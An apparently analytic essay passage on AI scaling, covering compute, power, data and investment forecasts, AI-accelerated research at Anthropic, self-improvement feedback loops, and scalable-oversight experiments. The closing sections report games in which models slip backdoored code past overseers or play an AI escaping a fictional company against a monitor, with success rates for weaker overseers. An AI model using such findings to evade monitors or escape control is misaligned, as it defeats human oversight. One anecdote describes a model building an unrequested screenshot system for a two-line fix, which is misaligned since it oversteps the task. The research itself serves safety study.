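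The best team size of 16 is specific to that game and its rules, and training can probably raise it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move from teams organised by written prompts to agents trained to cooperate, as OpenAI has since done. Comparisons at equal compute also miss one advantage of teams. A single agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a developer with a very large budget may need to divide the work among several agents to spend it well.

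*AIが“一から”Cコンパイラを作る 16体のClaudeチームが成功* (Raymond, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, without continuous human help. The project took about 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini had to set up strict automatic tests. He took the compiler's remaining weaknesses as a sign that the model had reached its limits.

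### A range for each budget

The compiler cost an average of $10 per session, so the same model could serve as a $10 assistant or as a $20,000 team that builds a compiler. A model that solves 20% of a set of problems at one budget may solve 80% at a hundred times that budget. A model can therefore be below the usefulness threshold on a small budget and above the manageability limit on a large one, so the range between the two has to be stated for a given budget.

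The formula for how long the range lasts can take this into account. If 1,000 times the inference compute is worth 100 times the training compute, then multiplying the running budget by b is worth multiplying effective training compute by b^(2/3). U, M and g keep their meanings, except that U and M now assume an ordinary running budget. If people spend b_u times that budget on useful work, and a dangerous attempt uses b_d times that budget, the range lasts

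T = [log(M / U) − (2/3) × log(b_d / b_u)] / log(g)

With a hundredfold range, tenfold yearly growth and equal budgets, the range lasts two years (T = 2), as before. If a dangerous attempt gets 30 times the budget of useful work, the range lasts about one year, and at 1,000 times the range vanishes. If useful work gets 30 times the budget of a dangerous attempt, the range lasts about three years. The exponent of 2/3 is very rough, and it cannot hold where the inference curve has levelled off.

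Without limits, the amount of compute available per task probably favours harmful uses over useful ones. Useful work consists of many tasks, so the compute each one needs matters, while a single harmful act can justify a large amount. But someone has to supply that compute. An AI system that tried to use a thousand times its normal allowance inside a company's data centre would have to get hold of the chips without anyone noticing. A strict cap on a system's compute is therefore a safeguard, and it widens the range in which the system stays useful and manageable.

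Ord expects heavy use of inference to make openly released and stolen weights less important, because running a model at full strength would be expensive. He also thinks it could undermine rules that identify dangerous models by their training compute, since training compute would no longer indicate what a model can do. If the price of any given capability falls fast, as Epoch AI argues, high costs will only temporarily limit who can run these models at full strength.

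Safety test results also depend on the budget. If a model fails a dangerous task at $10 per attempt, it has been shown to be below the limit only for people or AI systems that cannot spend much more. Evaluators can get evidence about larger budgets by testing at several and plotting success against cost. If the curve flattens well below success, that is reassuring, at least for that way of running the model. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model may be above the limit for anyone who can spend ten times as much.

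## How long compute, data, power and money can keep growing

Because each further gain takes a multiplication of compute, the future of scaling depends on how many multiplications are left. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study from 2024, researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade:

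| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity, with training spread across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Production of AI chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images, audio and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the training run | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The delays arise because a network processes text one layer at a time. A larger model has more layers to run in sequence, and adding chips does not shorten that sequence.

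Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, or 2.6 tenfold steps. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale by early 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extended the trend to about 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and named investment as a key uncertainty.

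### Chips

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI could run on the electrical capacity it had disclosed, and finds that its computing power had grown about fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

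That share cannot rise forever. If the two companies started 2026 with 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, they would hold all of it by mid-2029. If the world's stock tripled every year, as it did in 2025, they would reach that point in 2031. They would have to slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and others also want chips. Frontier compute could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, since even flat spending adds chips and newer chips are better.

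### Electricity

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 megawatts of power (Epoch AI, 2026), more than the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego draws on average. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page. But the largest site in Epoch AI's list of plans, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean the record takes about 16 months to double. Either the record is starting to grow more slowly, or companies have not yet announced their largest sites.

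Construction times are a reason to expect slower growth. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical for such a cluster, and one to three years for a very large data centre. When construction takes longer, a company has to commit its money earlier, perhaps before it knows whether its last expansion paid off.

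Developers can also spread one run over several sites. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the power such a run would need in 2030, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts. If the trend continues, a 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer training by a factor of 3, which leaves about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. For supply, the study assumed that US data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI, and that the largest company would hold a third of it and put 80% of that share into one run. That would give the run 8 gigawatts, with a range from 2 to 45.

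Later forecasts of the power a training run would need range from over 4 gigawatts to about 10. The lower figure comes from a report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, summarized in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. The same report raises the possible US supply for AI to more than 50 gigawatts. Under the shares Epoch AI assumed in 2024, one run could use about 13 gigawatts of that. Arranging that much power would be very hard, but these figures do not rule out a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

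### Text

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of public text. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run of C FLOP needs √(20C/6) tokens, so a run of 10^29 FLOP needs about 580 trillion, which is within Epoch AI's range for all public text. The experiments on repeated data showed that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on new text, and doing so would cut the need for distinct text to roughly 150 trillion tokens. A developer who trains a smaller model for longer needs more. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI therefore thinks frontier runs could use up public text before 2030.

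The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* is more pessimistic, calling text "plausibly in some trouble" even at 2026 levels of compute. It adds that a data shortage would stop developers from using the scaling laws to build better models, but would not make the laws false.

Images, audio and video might expand the stock of training data tenfold or more, though it is unclear how much they improve a model's reasoning. Models can also write training data themselves. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1 generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions written by humans. Generating training data this way works best where a computer can check the answers, so a shortage of text would probably shift scaling towards mathematics and programming before stopping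 it altogether.

### Money

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* puts the cost of hardware for the largest runs of 2030 at about $200 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI during 2026 and still not meet demand. Epoch AI put industry-wide investment at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or spend their reserves.

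So far lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deal, backs $30 billion of the chip debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the backed debt but wanted 8.5% on the unbacked part, which is repaid last.

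Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on scaling. The evidence for this is good for the next year or two, but it comes from one company with unusually fast growth. A slump in demand for AI would also hurt the borrower and its backer at the same time.

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year will require investment to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute will probably stop growing at its recent rate around 2030, more likely for lack of money than for lack of power or data.

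### Better methods and the width of the range

Capability can keep rising after growth in compute slows, because better methods get more from each operation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that such methods double effective compute every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Epoch AI's more recent best estimate is tenfold a year, and the top of its interval is fiftyfold.

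Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things. Estimates based on prediction error are lower than those based on test scores, because better-chosen data and RL improve skills such as mathematics more than they improve the prediction of web pages. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model looks very efficient to anyone who leaves out the compute used for the large one. Some figures measure the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

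Some methods, like the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so researchers who test the same method at different sizes get different results.

The formula for the width of the range shows how much the disagreement matters. For a hundredfold range, T is 2 / log(g), where g is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain from methods:

| Yearly growth in compute | Methods improve 2.8-fold | Methods improve 10-fold |
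| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold (the recent trend) | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 2.5-fold (the growth in chip sales) | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.4-fold (flat spending, better chips) | 3.4 years | 1.7 years |

Even if spending stopped growing entirely, the time systems spend in the range would not double unless methods improved more slowly than the first column assumes. Methods probably would improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to find better ones, though help from AI systems with the research could speed this up.

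### Why smaller developers might catch up

Gundlach and colleagues use the same quantities to ask how long a rich developer can stay ahead. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a frontier developer who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. Both train on the same kind of text, and the loss follows a Chinchilla-style law:

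L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The gap between them after t years is

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap has to close eventually. With their numbers:

| Years | Frontier budget | Frontier loss above the floor | Meek loss above the floor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
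| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after just over three years. After that, the frontier developer has little loss left to remove, while the meek developer still removes a fifth of its remaining loss every year. With Kaplan's much smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years.

In this analysis, people who only want to run a good model catch up faster. If running costs fall tenfold, they can afford to run a model ten times as large, which normally takes 100 times as much compute to train.

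The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had moved much closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

### When the lead lasts

The paper itself says the result is doubtful when developers use RL or synthetic data, since models then no longer approach a fixed body of human text. The result may also fail in contests, where a small advantage can decide the winner.

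*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out which measures of performance show a closing gap between two developers whose compute grows at different rates. The gap closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, because both developers approach the same ceiling. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the log of the log of compute, log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly. If one developer's compute grows as 14^t and the other's as 3.9^t, the gap in log C keeps widening, while the gap in log(log C) settles at about 0.66.

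Time horizons have no maximum. Suppose that both developers start with a horizon of one hour, that horizons grow as the square root of effective compute, and that an agent's chance of failing is constant throughout a task:

| Years | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Meek success on one-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
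| 2 | 14 hours | 3.9 hours | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | 196 hours | 15 hours | 99.6% | 96% |

Given the same two models, someone with one-hour tasks soon has little reason to pay for the frontier model, while someone with month-long projects has more reason every year. The meek result therefore still holds under a different objective if people want a fixed job done, but fails if longer or harder jobs keep being worth more.

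### What catching up means for control

Many dangerous tasks require only a fixed level of ability, so a model could guide a novice through making a particular weapon without being the best in the world. Suppose such a model now costs $500 million to train, which only a leading developer can afford. With the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, someone with $500,000 could train an equally capable one in about five years. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, it would take 2.6 years. The calculation assumes that everybody gets the better methods, so secrecy could lengthen the wait. Copying could shorten it, and Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper models with openly available weights have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year.

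This affects the manageability limit, which depends on who operates a system. The first developer may be able to control it with monitors, isolated computers and well-trained staff. A few years later, people with none of these will run equally capable systems, and some of them will remove the safeguards on purpose. A system can therefore go from below the limit to above it as it becomes common, without any change in its abilities.

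Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the frontier developer has a large lead a "governance window", in which regulators have few companies to watch and trusted organisations can develop safety procedures. They suggest that a safe organisation could lengthen this window by investing more. The extra investment would also create dangerous abilities sooner and concentrate power, so it helps only if the organisation uses the time for safety.

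Where attackers and defenders compete, the side with more resources may keep its advantage. A chess program on any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but a program with more compute can still beat the one on the phone. Similarly, defenders with frontier models might stay ahead of attackers with older ones, at least in software security. It is much harder to see how a better model would undo the release of a pathogen.

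### Stopping at "good enough"

Developers might also stop because customers no longer want to pay for anything better. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares AI to airliners, as the OECD did. In the 1960s Boeing cared more about its planned supersonic aircraft than about the 747, but aircraft stopped getting faster because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and noise. He describes how one of Anthropic's Fable models, asked to fix a small display bug, built its own system for taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. He thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also notes reports that open models on ordinary computers are now nearly as useful for programming as the best models of late 2025.

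He says training costs rise fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figure is about the same for compute but only about half that for cost. His argument depends only on costs rising faster than the value of better models, but there was little sign of that in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30%. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing fourfold a year.

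Some of that revenue could come from customers using adequate models more, rather than needing better ones. But models are not yet good enough for at least one employer. According to its *Publications* page, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Similar signs of a slowdown have misled people before. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that compute for the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly and that users often downloaded mid-sized models even when larger ones were free. Spending has since multiplied. Raffel's argument may still prove right for one kind of work at a time, starting with recipes and small bugs and ending with research.

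If it does, scaling will stop where customers are satisfied, and that point has no particular connection to where systems become unmanageable. Other people could also keep gaining capabilities after a halt at the frontier. Raffel would like researchers to concentrate on shrinking good-enough models, which would let more people use them. He gives a self-spreading computer worm as one example of how much a modest model can do with the right software around it.

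## Laboratory records: whether AI research assistance raises the returns

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better methods. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied by hand, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. If this help speeds up research enough, it could offset diminishing returns, and systems would pass through the useful and manageable range sooner.

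### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal records and interviewed about 15 of its key staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It published its conclusions on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The records covered benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

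METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that the true multiple could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

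METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Compute kept growing and contributing to progress, but its growth did not speed up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace had gone from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. AI would then have raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, or by a factor of about 1.7. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025.

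Staff told METR that AI helps them mainly as an assistant and seldom contributes on its own. But in informal polls on the company's chat system, those who used its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

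A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time on work that AI speeds up 12-fold and the other half waiting for experiments to run. With AI, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, so it runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast assistance would only double its speed, unless AI also helped researchers choose better experiments or run fewer of them.

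METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This does not rule out slower progress. METR is also not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Why the doubling is hard to check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched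 his own.

METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Most of its staff on the project, but not all, came to believe in the doubling. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

The same acceleration is much harder to see in released models, which outsiders can examine. The best score on Epoch AI's own index, which covers all developers, has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would support an interpretation of one jump at Claude Mythos and little change otherwise. Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens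 the case for a lasting acceleration, but outsiders cannot test those models.

The two indexes may also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. He thinks coding matters more for speeding up AI research, so he would watch Anthropic's index more closely.

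Another possibility is that Anthropic started slowly. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. If Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year while a typical leading developer's rose by 14, an increase to 19 would nearly double Anthropic's pace but put it only 36% above the typical one. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently and the index has at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

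The claim is large enough to warrant caution. On Epoch AI's best estimates, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years' growth into one, a 2,500-fold gain. If compute still contributes only a fivefold gain, methods must contribute 500-fold a year instead of tenfold. Either Anthropic's methods are improving extraordinarily fast, or a point on the index now takes less effective compute than it used to. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends so heavily on compute and research has diminishing returns.

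### Anthropic's own estimates

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version that was less definite. In that version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

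Later estimates are similar. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's own figure is 1.9, which Infobae explains is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic and METR disagree less than it seems. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's headline figure covers the company's overall rate of progress, whatever the cause. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of about 1.7, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the factor is "not yet" two.

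The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Progress can therefore be fast while systems are still below the manageability limit, although faster progress leaves less time before they reach it.

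### When improvement sustains itself

Each improvement in AI speeds up research, but it also makes the next improvement harder because the easiest discoveries have already been made. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on which effect is stronger. Progress sustains itself only if each gain in capability speeds up research by at least as much as it makes the next gain harder. If the speedup is larger than that, progress accelerates.

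Take a developer with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, whose first doubling of effective compute takes four months. Suppose that each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. The table shows how long the first five doublings take, depending on how much each one speeds up research:

| Speed-up of research from each doubling | Months for each doubling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
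| 1.5-fold | 4, 5.3, 7.1, 9.5, 12.6 | 39 months |
| 2-fold | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0, 1.6 | 13 months |

In the top row, progress slows down even though AI helps a great deal. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would take less than 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months in total. No real process could fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months, so a shortage of chips, data or time for experiments would have to end the acceleration.

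One measure of the loop's strength is r, the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of the added difficulty. It is 0.58 in the top row, 1 in the middle and 1.32 in the bottom. A 1% gain in capability eventually leads to a further gain of r% through faster research.

Real developers also keep adding chips and staff, and this outside push makes even a weak loop important. A 1% gain from outside leads to another r%, which leads to another r²%, and so on. When r is below 1, these add up to

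1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.4, progress settles at about 1.7 times the pace that adding chips and staff would produce alone. At 0.7, it settles at 3.3 times that pace. In both cases, progress would slow if the developer stopped adding chips and staff. Only with r at 1 or above could the loop sustain the pace by itself.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI progress as a network of causes with several feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one variable when another changes by 1%. In a hypothetical loop, a 1% gain in capability adds 0.6% to research effort, 1% more research effort eventually improves methods by 0.5%, and better methods raise effective compute one for one, so the loop's strength is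 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. One low elasticity weakens the whole loop, so even very capable coding agents barely strengthen it if more code hardly improves the methods.

By their rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They published this in September, before METR's assessment came out. Ramez Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 if the threshold is 1.

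METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI accounts for 0.8 of a pace of 2, it supplies 40% of current progress, and once growth has settled, that share equals r. With r at 0.4, the loop would have to become 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. METR's low figure of 1.3 for the acceleration gives an r of about 0.18, which agrees with the top of Naam's range, and its high figure of 3 gives about 0.53. All three values are below 1, the level at which the loop would sustain itself. But growth may not have settled yet, and a stronger loop would produce similar figures in its first year. AI also gave some help before October 2025, which the calculation counts as part of the outside push.

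Naam cites other evidence that people are still essential. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Anthropic's chart of its own research shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none of them autonomously. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway rise to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

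This is good evidence against a fully automatic loop in 2026, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up, because assistants that need frequent correction can still save researchers a lot of time. It may also soon be out of date. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, who expects AI to be capable of helping a good deal with safety research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

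Loops can also run through several companies at once. If four similar developers each have an internal loop of 0.4, and each gains 0.25% from every 1% improvement at each of the other three, the combined strength is 0.4 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.15. The industry then passes the threshold although no company does alone. This lends some support to McCandlish's argument for secrecy, since redactions that slow the spread of methods also weaken the combined loop. But the redactions also keep regulators and other researchers from seeing how strong the loop is.

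### Less time inside the range

The loop does not have to sustain itself to shorten the time that systems spend in the range. In the formula for the width of the range, log(M/U) / log(g), the denominator doubles if effective compute doubles twice as fast, so the time halves. For a hundredfold range, and with compute growing fivefold a year before any acceleration:

| Acceleration | Methods first improving 10-fold a year | Methods first improving 2.8-fold a year |
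| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 months | 21 months |
| 1.3 times | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1.9 times | 7 months | 11 months |
| 3 times | 5 months | 7 months |

The table assumes that METR's estimates for Anthropic's index apply to effective compute, and that every leading developer speeds up as much as Anthropic.

A shorter time in the range would matter less if AI sped up safety research as much as capability research. With tenfold yearly growth and safeguards that raise the limit threefold a year, a hundredfold range lasts 3.8 years, as before. If both kinds of progress become twice as fast, it lasts 1.9 years, and people get about as much safety work done in half the time. If only capability speeds up, it lasts 1.3 years, and people get about a third as much safety work done. This last case is a real danger because AI helps most where a computer can check the results, and a computer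 can't check the results of much safety research. Laws and agreements between governments are unlikely to speed up much in either case.

Progress could also speed up more for some skills than for others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI might get better at optimising research benchmarks without getting better at a wider variety of valuable work. Suppose that, at the old pace, systems would be able to do useful open-ended safety research in two years and break through their safeguards in four. The range in which they are both useful and manageable would last two years. If both skills develop twice as fast, the range starts after one year and lasts one year. But if only the ability to break through safeguards develops twice as fast, because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked, systems gain that ability after two years, just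 as they become useful for the research, and the range disappears.

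## Oversight experiments: how control holds up as the overseen system gets stronger

Faster research brings systems to the manageability limit sooner, but where that limit lies depends partly on how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Researchers can study this safely with two existing models of different capability. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a system whose work people cannot fully follow. Researchers then measure how well the weaker model supervises the stronger one as the capability gap grows.

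### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play games in which one side tries to thwart oversight and the other tries to stop it. From the results they calculated Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If the overseer's score is G and the overseen system's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

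p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same score as the system it oversees wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11, and if it is 800 points behind, it wins one in 101.

Each model got two scores per game, one for each role. The team measured general capability using the models' Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers.

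The team expected skill at a game to depend on general capability g in three stages:

- Below some level g₁, the model cannot play properly, and its score stays at a low plateau E₁.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the score rises in a straight line, E₁ + a(g − g₁).
- Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and its score stays at a high plateau E₂.

All three stages appeared in a simple test game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count and the first to reach 21 wins. For the oversight games, the team dropped any plateau that the data did not support. The upper plateau matters for control because, if overseers reach it before the systems they oversee, any further gain in capability helps only those systems.

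### The four games

In Mafia, five overseers talk and vote to find the one hidden opponent among them. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and an overseer who cannot see the source text picks a winner. In backdoor code, one model adds hidden behaviour to a working program and the overseer inspects the result. In wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

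| Game | Overseer's score as capability rises | Overseen system's score | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's score of 51.7% is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It looks best only beside the other games, which a random player almost never wins. The debate result also depends on the questions, which came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the judges' scores were also mostly flat.

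Oversight looks weakest against backdoored code, where greater capability helps the overseen system much more than the overseer. Stronger models got more backdoors past the overseer only because more of their altered programs worked. Overseers caught working backdoors about as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them. If that pattern holds, the stronger models' advantage should shrink once every model can write working backdoors.

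### Oversight in steps

The success rates in the table are for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Google DeepMind's plan to have each generation of aligned AI help align the next has the same form. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

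Using more steps makes each one easier but adds another chance to fail. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that both sides' scores rise one point for each point of general capability. The formula then gives:

| Number of steps | Success across a gap of 400 | Success across a gap of 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
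| 8 | 37% | 27% |

The best plan uses steps of 200 points in both cases, each with a 76% chance of success. Doubling the gap doubles the number of steps, so the overall chance of success falls from 58% to 33%. The rates therefore keep falling as the target system gets stronger, even when the developer picks the best number of steps. In this example, the overall chance of success halves for about every 500 points added to the gap.

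The real games differ from the example because the overseer and the overseen system benefit from added capability at different rates. In Mafia, debate and wargames, capability helps the overseer more, so later steps are easier than earlier ones and taking more steps helps. In backdoor code, later steps are harder, and the best number of steps is two for some gaps and one for larger gaps.

### How far the games stand in for real oversight

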